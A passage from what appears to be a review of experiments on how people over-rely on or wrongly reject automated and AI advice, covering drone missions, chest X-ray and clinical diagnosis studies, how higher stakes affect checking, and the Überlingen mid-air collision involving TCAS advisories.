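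The dashboard looks worse in the last row of the table, which counts only cases in which a participant first disagreed with a wrong verdict. There were just six wrong verdicts. The dashboard may have persuaded some people to abandon correct judgments while helping others notice errors they had at first accepted. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's coherent answers made people less inclined to inspect the evidence. Its users found it slightly more useful than the dashboard but made slightly fewer correct decisions.

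### Navigators, nuclear operators and air traffic controllers

Researchers have also tested transparent displays with professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) studied nuclear plant control. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, studies of experts in these and other fields have generally found that transparency improves performance. They also advise care in fields such as navigation, where time can be critical.

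These results don't show which of the two errors transparency reduced. Plant operators often supervise a system and step in when necessary, instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time. A display can help them keep track of what the system is doing without making them better at spotting wrong advice. In a real control room, new displays can also change who does which job, which can affect the whole crew in ways that a test of one display would miss.

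*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how professionals use such a display. Controllers thought aloud as they watched two automated agents direct simulated traffic. For any aircraft, the display marked as "relevant" the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and chose one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, planned the routes of many aircraft together and displayed the plans.

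The controllers could work out from the markings why Hawk was too cautious in one case. It had treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". In another case, they could not tell from the display why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that any competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. They welcomed Falcon's complete plans but found them a lot to interpret.

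The controllers only observed and did not have to accept or reject instructions, so the study did not measure rates of over-reliance or under-reliance. Some of the faults they found were not safety errors. Procter and colleagues note that an agent can be safe and transparent and still lose controllers' trust because it doesn't meet their professional standards. If controllers rejected its safe instructions for that reason, a display that showed its methods more clearly could increase under-reliance.

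### Explanations of chest X-rays

In the drone task, a wrong recommendation always came with a flaw in the displayed calculation, but a medical explanation can be factually correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, the text may accurately describe a shadow at the base of a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied such cases with 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with an AI system that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was correct 70% of the time. They saw 20 images with each of four displays: the suggestion alone, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the system, a short written explanation, or the text and heat map together. Three experienced radiologists had separately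 judged whether each suggestion was correct and how much correct information each explanation contained.

Averaged over all the images, participants made about equally accurate decisions with each of the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, they were about six percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and about seven points less accurate with text alone than with text and heat maps together. Text was most harmful when a wrong diagnosis came with a mostly correct explanation. Participants were then about ten points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

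When the AI gave a poor explanation for a correct diagnosis, participants were about six points more accurate with text alone than with either display that included a heat map. With text, they accepted the AI's suggestions more readily, whether the explanation was good or poor. Across all the images, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

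Text and heat map together worked well when correct diagnoses had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. Participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. A heat map centred on the wrong part of the chest may have given them a reason to doubt a fluent text.

A doctor looking at one X-ray can't tell whether the explanation matches the diagnosis in this way without knowing whether the diagnosis is correct. But before installing a system, a hospital could measure how often mismatches occur. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to give an even spread of explanation quality, so their study doesn't show how common mismatches would be in practice.

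Participants' preferences were a poor guide to the best display. They ranked text highest and heat maps lowest. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four displays used the same image classifier.

### Biased systems in hospital diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues published a larger clinical experiment in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, along with chest X-rays and test results. The clinicians estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw images showing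 which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved with no AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images for the biased models showed the AI using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These images were useful evidence against the predictions, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI.

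The difference of about two points between biased predictions with and without explanations was not significant. The plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the images may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 would have recovered less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost with the biased models. To benefit from such an image, a clinician must notice the highlighted bone, understand that the highlight shows what drove the prediction, realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and then set the prediction aside.

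Other experiments have also found that explanations do little to prevent over-reliance. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. People finished faster with explanations and often made more accurate decisions, but they over-relied on the system as much as they did without explanations, and sometimes more. The results with the drone missions were similar.

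### Nurses and an early-warning system

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their experiment with an AI system that predicted how likely intensive-care patients were to need emergency help. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked with no AI, the predicted percentage, highlights on the patient data that mattered most, or both the percentage and the highlights.

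The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. The most accurate AI predictions improved this separation by 53–67%, while the most misleading reduced it by 96–120%. A 100% reduction means that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger one means that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

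Adding highlights to the predictions made no significant difference. Highlights alone helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but less. Participants had the relevant data, and without AI they easily judged some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. Misleading predictions apparently changed how they read the data.

These percentages describe the best and worst predictions in ten cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether the system would do more good than harm on an ordinary ward. That depends on how often it misleads nurses and how serious each kind of error is.

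### Newer clinical systems

Many medical-imaging systems explain their answers with heat maps or similar images, which still seem to add little to the answer alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Because the explanation always came last, that improvement would also include any benefit from looking at the scan again. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

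Some favourable results come from studies that couldn't have detected over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped clinicians make more accurate decisions, but all the advice they received was correct.

An AI's explanation can help people even when its answer is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On some tasks that both they and the AI had got wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led them to the right answer. The explanation apparently prompted them to reconsider their own reasoning. Clinicians with more confidence in their first reading might not react the same way.

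The biggest change is in what the systems can do. Newer ones explain their recommendations in ordinary language and can answer questions about them. This suits users but may make wrong answers more persuasive, as happened with the X-ray texts and the security chatbot. Some also carry out several steps of a task instead of giving one recommendation, so a clinician may have to check several actions. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found 13 reports of systems that met its definition. Only two evaluated nurses working with the AI in live practice. None showed lasting benefits for patients or tested how anyone would be held to account, or a patient compensated, after an AI error.

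### Time, expertise and the raw data

In both control and clinical tasks, explanations often help people accept correct outputs but seldom help them reject wrong ones. In control tasks, they often save time too. The main difference is that several clinical displays made people more likely to follow a wrong output, while most of the drone displays did not.

| Experiment | Operators | Correct or standard outputs | Wrong or biased outputs |
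|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, fuller display | Students | Accepted more often | No detectable change |
| Gegoff and colleagues, fuller display | Students and the public | Handled better | No detectable change |
| Nguyen and colleagues, chatbot | People with AI knowledge | Accepted more often | Accepted more often |
| Kayser and colleagues, text | Doctors and medical students | Accepted more often when the explanation was poor | Accepted more often when the explanation was good |
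| Jabbour and colleagues, images | Hospital clinicians | Slightly more accurate | No significant change |

Lack of time doesn't explain the results well. Gegoff's participants had 60 seconds for each mission but took only 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with the fuller display, so they could have spent much longer checking. The X-ray readers took about 36 seconds without an explanation and 43 seconds with text, but the extra time didn't protect them from misleading texts. Time may matter more when operators have several jobs at once. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that in earlier drone experiments, other tasks or severe time pressure made people use advice less well, and transparency did not offset this harm.

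Expertise can't be the whole explanation either. The students learned all the rules of the drone task in a short training session, yet they were better at it than the system advising them and rejected 72% of its wrong recommendations even with the basic display. The clinicians had years of training but a harder problem, and they were right only 73% of the time without AI. The important factor is probably how well people can do the particular task alone, though even this is not enough. The nursing participants handled some cases easily until they saw a misleading prediction. The AI Frontiers article says that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

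Being able to compare an explanation with raw data fits the pattern better. In the drone task, participants could check each part of the calculation against the map, and a calculation that passed every check led to the right recommendation. In the X-ray study, a reader could confirm that the explanation described a shadow accurately and still accept the wrong disease. Checking the explanation did not verify the diagnosis, and a successful check may even have given the reader false confidence.

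But being able to check the advice was not enough in the drone task, where the fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. Two features of the task may explain this. When the system overlooked something, the only sign was a missing symbol, which people can easily fail to notice. Also, about 10% of the correct recommendations contained an error too small to matter, so a student who found an error still had to work out whether it changed the answer. In the maze experiments, by contrast, a route through a wall was plainly wrong. These studies differ in time, expertise and ease of checking, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't separate them.

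### How far students stand in for professionals

Students are reasonable participants for some of these questions. No professional has years of experience with the invented rules of the drone task, and comparing a graph with a map takes no special training. Studies of navigators, plant operators and other experts have also generally found benefits from transparency, which suggests that the benefits are not limited to students.

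Students can't stand in for professionals when checking a system's output depends on knowledge from the job. A student might have accepted Hawk's warning about the faster aircraft, because controllers learn from experience that 12 knots hardly matters. Professionals may therefore benefit more from a display that shows which facts the system considered. They may also reject more outputs that are safe but unconventional.

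These experiments don't show that professionals over-rely less than students. In Jabbour's experiment, biased predictions lowered the accuracy of practising hospital clinicians by 11 points. The nursing experiment included only a dozen nurses, too few for a useful comparison with its 450 students.

Even professionals behave differently in an experiment if the system is wrong much more often than the one they use at work. The drone and X-ray systems were wrong in 10–35% of cases, which gave participants frequent reminders to check. Gegoff's participants rejected fewer wrong recommendations when the system was 90% reliable than when it was 65% reliable. An operator whose system is wrong once in a thousand outputs may go for weeks without seeing an explanation they should reject, which a two-hour session can't reproduce.

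## Whether higher stakes make people more careful with recommendations

Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation in a laboratory experiment may lose a few cents, while an operator who does the same at work may injure somebody. Many people therefore expect operators to check recommendations more carefully and over-rely on them less than experiments suggest.

The earlier calculation of a check's value partly supports this expectation. A check that exposes every error saves at most (1 − *p*)*A*, so if the loss from accepting a wrong output (*A*) grows tenfold, the check is worth up to ten times as much. But higher stakes alone are not a reason to reject more outputs, because the acceptance threshold, *A*/(*A* + *R*), stays the same if the loss from rejecting a correct output (*R*) also grows tenfold. In that case, operators should work harder at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones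 (a higher d′) without becoming more or less inclined to accept them (the same c). They should become more sceptical only if *A* grows by a larger factor than *R*.

### Creating risk in an experiment

Few experiments have tested whether higher stakes make people more careful with recommendations. *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study of payment schemes and AI advice, says that the effect of incentives on people who make decisions with AI advice is largely unexplored. A review, *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, calls the research on risk limited. The main obstacle is that researchers can't ethically put participants in real danger, so they have to find a substitute.

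The simplest way to simulate high stakes is to tell participants a story in which mistakes have terrible consequences, but they may not feel any danger. Other researchers threaten a small real loss. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. Those participants felt more at risk, but overall their performance, attention and trust in the system did not differ from those of the other participants. They reported slightly more trust only when the workload was high. Chancey and colleagues (2017) threatened a longer session without extra pay, and found that trust helped to explain compliance only under that threat.

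A simulation can make danger feel physical. Hoesterey and Onnasch built one in virtual reality, where participants could fall from a height without getting hurt.

### Checking a diagnosis 70 metres up

In *The effect of risk on trust attitude and trust behavior* (2023), Hoesterey and Onnasch report on 65 people who wore a headset and repaired transmitter masts on an imaginary planet. To reach each mast, they crossed a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Six atmospheric conditions could damage the ramp, and each required a different protective coating. The wrong coating caused the ramp to start cracking, and participants who didn't get back in time fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene faded to white.

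An automated aid helped them identify the condition. For 31 people, it only narrowed the six possibilities to three, so they had to read instruments to finish the diagnosis. The other 34 received a finished diagnosis and instructions for mixing the coating. They could follow these without reading instruments, although the researchers had told them to always verify the diagnosis.

People given the finished diagnosis took more of the readings needed to verify it at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also spent longer on each repair, 42.6 seconds compared with 38.7. Their checking declined over the session at both heights, but much less at 70 metres. The danger changed their behaviour even though they did not report trusting the aid less.

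Even at 70 metres, people given a finished diagnosis checked less than people given partial help. Hoesterey and Onnasch conclude that danger reduces inappropriate trust but doesn't eliminate it, and that earlier experiments may have exaggerated the harm from highly automated aids. But comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure inappropriate trust, because people with partial help couldn't do the task without reading the instruments. The change in checking between heights within the finished-diagnosis group is better evidence.

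The aid was also never wrong, so skipping a check did no harm, and the experiment could not test whether people who checked more would have caught more errors. Hoesterey and Onnasch excluded three people who never checked a diagnosis, which removed the most extreme cases of reliance from the results.

Drivers in a simulator also became more watchful when researchers raised the risk. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people to ride in a self-driving car on a motorway, where they could watch online videos. The riskier drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove. On average, drivers took over manually 3.3 times in the riskier drive and 1.3 times in the safer one. They spent 27% of their time looking at the videos in the riskier drive, compared with 42% in the safer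 one.

But in the riskier drive the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. A driver who sees this has reason to think the system is less reliable, and so to check it more, even if a crash would be no more harmful. The experiment raised both the apparent chance of an error and the harm it could do, so we can't tell how much of the change came from each.

### Longer decisions and more over-reliance

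In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), online participants looked at pictures of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each one had a bone disease, defined as having at least two of a set of symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same pictures in a different order with an AI system's recommendations, of which 28 were correct and 12 were wrong. After exclusions, 24 people remained in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

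The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and its treatment low-risk. They could earn a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. Their bonus was £4.50, but it would start to shrink below 90%. (Everyone eventually received £4.50.)

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to decide more slowly, be more accurate and over-rely less. They did take longer with the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and accepted significantly more of its wrong recommendations (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). The bonus gave them no obvious reason to do so, since accepting every recommendation would have made them right 70% of the time and they needed 90% for the full bonus. They had seen the AI get 14 of 20 cases right during practice, so they could have known that following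 it would not be enough.

The evidence for this is weaker when looking only at cases where participants were right at first and the AI was wrong. The median participant kept the correct judgment in 42% of these cases when stakes were low and 33% when they were raised, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Each participant saw only 12 wrong recommendations, and not all of them counted in this analysis, so a few decisions could have changed a person's score considerably.

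Johnson also examined whether people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct judgment. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds that they would. In the raised-stakes group, the odds ratio was about a third as large (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99), so extra time made almost no difference to the odds. Johnson says participants under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but these estimates support only the weaker conclusion that deliberation stopped helping. People may also have spent longer on the cases they found hardest, so the extra time may not have caused any of these results.

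Johnson suggests that the creatures were so complicated that people were unsure of their own judgment and, under pressure, turned to the AI. They may have been reluctant to make a fresh choice, which psychologists call decision inertia, or they may have felt less responsible for a mistake if the AI had made it too. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. The two groups may not even have felt different levels of pressure, since the median participant in both rated the importance of the diagnoses 5 out of 5.

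Higher rewards had the opposite effect in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where participants could see for certain whether a route crossed a wall. Johnson's participants could look at a creature for much longer and still be unsure whether it had a symptom. Higher stakes may motivate people to try harder, but trying harder reduces over-reliance only if it lets them determine whether the recommendation is correct.

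### Paying people not to guess

An operator who can't settle a question may do best to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether paying for accuracy makes people more willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model would almost always answer wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

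In the third of four studies, some participants could ask for the AI's advice and others could not. Half of each group earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. A reminder of these payments appeared with every question.

| | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
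| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when the AI was available. Payment didn't improve accuracy without the AI, which suggests that it helped by making people rely less on bad advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and payment still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. Payment must therefore also have made people override more of the advice they saw.

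Even so, most people with access to the AI kept answering when they should have declined. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with access to the AI answered 92% of the questions in Study 3, and about 17% of those answers were correct. By that rule, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without the AI.

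Overconfidence probably explains much of this. In Study 2, paid participants rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 on average without the AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 74% sure of an answer has good reason to give it, even when a mistake costs money. Payment didn't significantly reduce confidence among people who could use the AI, so it made errors more costly without making participants realise how likely errors were.

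Reminders of the incentive also seemed to matter. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start, and participants did not become significantly more willing to decline. Study 3 added the reminders and dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, and participants then became more willing to decline both with and without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three studies that tested it.

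Because the advice was almost always wrong, participants could improve by distrusting all of it. These experiments therefore show that payment can reduce over-reliance, but not that it helps people distinguish good advice from bad. With a mostly correct system, the same distrust could increase under-reliance.

### Conflicting results with drones

The drone task described earlier is better suited to measuring both errors, because the advice is right on most missions. Loft and colleagues (2023) made mistakes cost more money on some missions than on others. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice, but also reported a higher workload.

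Tatasciore and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way in the first of their two studies of adjustable displays, but found no such benefit. The 73 students saw each mission labelled low-risk or high-risk and knew that a wrong choice on a high-risk mission would reduce their bonus more. The label had no detectable effect on how often they accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice, or on sensitivity (d′), response bias (c) or decision time. When they could choose between displays, they picked the fuller one on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

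One possible reason is that the students had no separate tool, like the calculator, for checking the advice. The six-second preview of each mission may also have left less room for extra effort to help. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the students ignored the risk, since the same incentive had worked before. But they didn't report measuring how risky the missions felt to the students, so that explanation remains possible.

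### Advice about dangerous routes

Studies that use stories to describe danger have also produced conflicting results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) asked people to plan routes with an automated aid, and participants relied on it less when the story described more hazards on the road.

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, found a shift in the other direction. Forty participants chose routes for a military convoy using an automated map and advice from a person. They followed the person's advice less when the routes were more open to attack, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But they may have been responding to the quality of the advice. According to Hoesterey and Onnasch, the person gave no reasons and, in the high-risk scenario, always contradicted the record of past attacks.

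*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) used a similar task with 126 students. Each student watched a video of an intelligence officer recommending one route while the map recommended another. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but did not trust the map any more or less. The researchers measured trust rather than which advice students followed, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. They also asked students how risky the task felt instead of varying the risk, so trusting the officer may have led students to perceive more risk.

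An operator who wants to be careful still has to decide which source to follow when two disagree. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a passenger jet and a cargo plane that collided in 2002. One pilot received an automated instruction to climb, and the other received one to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the first pilot to descend as well. That pilot followed the controller while the other followed the automated instruction, so both planes descended into each other's path.

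Experience can also change how people respond to the same danger. *Leading the Convoy* reports that military participants experienced the convoy task differently from civilians and made different decisions. Students who imagine leading a convoy may therefore be a poor guide to what soldiers would do, even if the story makes them feel at risk.

### Applying the results to dangerous work

Higher stakes often make people put in more effort, but they have much less consistent effects on over-reliance.

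| Experiment | What raised the stakes | Effort or use of the system | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | Height in virtual reality | More checking of a finished diagnosis | Not tested |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Bad weather, swerves and money | More watching of the road, more takeovers | Not tested |
| Loft and colleagues | Money | More checking | Less |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Money | No detectable change | No detectable change |
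| Johnson | Money and a story | Longer decisions | More |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | Money | Fewer requests for advice | Probably less, since accuracy rose |

The over-reliance rate in dangerous work may therefore be no lower than the rate measured in a low-stakes experiment. Operators may check more, but if the extra checking can't expose the error, they may over-rely as much as before. If Johnson's result holds up, they may over-rely more. Most of these experiments also don't measure how higher stakes affect under-reliance, which can be the more dangerous error.

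The value of checking an output depends on how often the system errs as well as how much each error costs. In the earlier example, errors cost 50 cents and the system was 80% correct, so a check was worth at most 10 cents. A check is also worth at most 10 cents when an error costs $1,000 but the system is wrong only once in 10,000 outputs. The operator then has no more reason to check any one output, even though an error costs 2,000 times as much. Experiments that raise the cost of errors while keeping them frequent may therefore exaggerate how much more people would check at work because of danger.

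People also get used to danger. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants' sense of risk fell between the first and last blocks of trials, particularly at 70 metres, even though they did only 16 repairs there. Operators may do the same dangerous job for years without an accident. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect the protective effect of danger to fade as people get used to it, but their experiment was too short to show how much it would fade.

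Finally, a pilot who accepts a wrong output may die in the crash, while a radiologist who does so endangers a patient. The virtual ramp is closer to the pilot's position. Johnson's story about sick creatures is closer to the radiologist's, but participants knew that no patient existed and had only a bonus to lose. Neither experiment reproduces the fear of harming another person or of having to answer for it.

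## Safety-critical work and the rejection of correct outputs

Operators aren't reliably better at judging outputs when the work is dangerous, so even careful operators will reject some correct ones. Whether an organisation can tolerate these errors depends on what happens after them. A doctor who dismisses a correct drug warning may have hours to reverse the decision, but a pilot who ignores a correct collision warning may have half a minute.

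### Five questions about a rejected output

- Is there a safe state to fall back on? A surgeon can often stop cutting, but an airliner can't stop in the air.
- Is there time to reconsider? An operator who rejects an output may notice the mistake if the situation develops slowly.
- Will another safeguard catch the event? A pharmacist may question a prescription after the doctor has dismissed a warning about it.
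- Can the loss be undone? A hospital can repeat a delayed scan, but it can't reverse a death.
- Who bears the loss? It may fall on the operator, or on a patient or passenger who had no part in the decision.

The first four affect *R*, the loss from rejecting a correct output, and therefore the acceptance threshold, *A*/(*A* + *R*). In the earlier example, the loss from an unanswered event was 1,000 times the loss from a needless response, and the threshold was about 0.1%. If a later safeguard catches 99% of the events that the operator wrongly dismisses, *R* falls from 1,000 to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. An alert with a 2% chance of being correct is then worth rejecting, although the event is as dangerous as before.

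This only works if the later safeguard doesn't fail for the same reasons as the operator. The fifth question doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects who should choose the numbers, because an operator who is safe from the consequences may give those consequences too little weight.

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft receive an instruction, their systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the instruction.

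The answers to all five questions weigh against rejecting a resolution advisory. Continuing on the present course is not a safe state, because that course risks a collision. Pilots have little time to reconsider, and TCAS is the last safeguard after air traffic control. A collision usually kills everyone aboard both aircraft, and the other aircraft's pilots may have done everything right.

The 2002 collision described earlier, between a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet, happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of July 1 and killed all 71 people aboard the two planes. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed it in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

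Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of a centre in Zurich. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system and tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down.

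The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to descend, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending.

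The controller then repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and also descended. They reported this 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was dealing with a third aircraft and did not hear them. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb faster, and the copilot again drew attention to it. TCAS can reverse its instructions during a manoeuvre, but only under strict conditions, which this encounter did not meet.

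The captain's choice to follow the controller was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also intervened. Either plan could have worked if both crews had followed it. The investigators could not establish why the captain preferred the controller's instruction. They suggest that he may have had great confidence in air traffic control, doubted TCAS, or not known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

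### Why pilots get a rule instead of an explanation

That last piece of information would have been a useful explanation, because a pilot who knows that the other aircraft is descending has an excellent reason to climb. But pilots can learn this in training, and a rule to follow every resolution advisory then lets them act on it without having to reason it through in five seconds.

An explanation in the cockpit would also help only if pilots could check it, and they have little to check it against. The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots in the dark. Pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's distance or relative height by eye at night and high altitude. The BFU concluded that in this situation the crew "has no better basis for a decision" than TCAS.

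The rule also makes each crew predictable to the other. If the pilots each weighed the evidence for themselves, two sensible decisions could still put both aircraft on the same path. Most outputs discussed so far are correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone else does, but coordinated advisories work properly only if each crew can count on the other to follow theirs.

In 2002 the rules did not make clear that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their own judgement. The Tupolev's manual banned manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator. BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller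 told them, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also recommended that pilots never be allowed to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

The Swiss regulator, FOCA, now states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must obey an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. There are still some exceptions, such as in the United States, where pilots may decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep a safe distance from it.

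### How often pilots follow the advice

Pilots often respond to TCAS advisories too weakly or too late. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 12 months of radar data, gathered before mid-2020 in the busiest part of European airspace, and analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The table shows what pilots had done eight seconds after the most common types of advisory, which allows time for the pilot to react and the aircraft to change direction.

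| Response after eight seconds | Climb | Descend | Level off | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 30% | 34% | 65% | 55% |
| Too weak | 41% | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| None | 24% | 23% | 2% | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Stronger than required | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Pilots complied least with the most demanding advisories. They did not respond to about a quarter of instructions to climb or descend, or moved in the wrong direction. Among aircraft flying level when they received such an instruction, as both aircraft were at Überlingen, 24 of 38 had not responded after eight seconds.

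A stricter method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed and makes no allowance for how the aircraft was moving when the advisory began. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that, by this measure, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and did the opposite in 34%. Many of the responses counted as opposite came from aircraft that were already climbing or descending fast and had not yet had time to stop. The airline association IATA recommends the more lenient method, which puts opposite responses at 1%.

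Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical distance between the aircraft at their closest point. In close encounters with a descend advisory, the average distance was 393 feet when the pilots followed it (five cases), 250 feet when they did not respond (nine cases) and 69 feet when they did the opposite (one case). Level-off advisories showed no clear pattern, partly because TCAS often issues them to aircraft that are converging quickly but were already going to level off 1,000 feet apart. Eurocontrol, which published the study, accepts that it can't directly show whether poor compliance made flying less safe, FlightGlobal reports.

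The radar data don't show the pilots' reasons either. Gaps in training may contribute. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots in cases where crews did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. False alarms may also contribute, through the cry wolf effect. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an earlier study in which pilots manoeuvred in the wrong direction in 23% of cases, and attributes such behaviour to frequent false alarms and pilots' own goals. However, some of those pilots may have been flying by sight.

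Even when pilots must obey an alert, unnecessary alerts still need to be reduced. The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, tried to balance safety against nuisance alerts, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). In *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, Airbus recommends one function that prevents some unnecessary advisories and another that lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre. The second leaves pilots little opportunity to respond late or too weakly.

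### Conflict warnings that controllers can ignore

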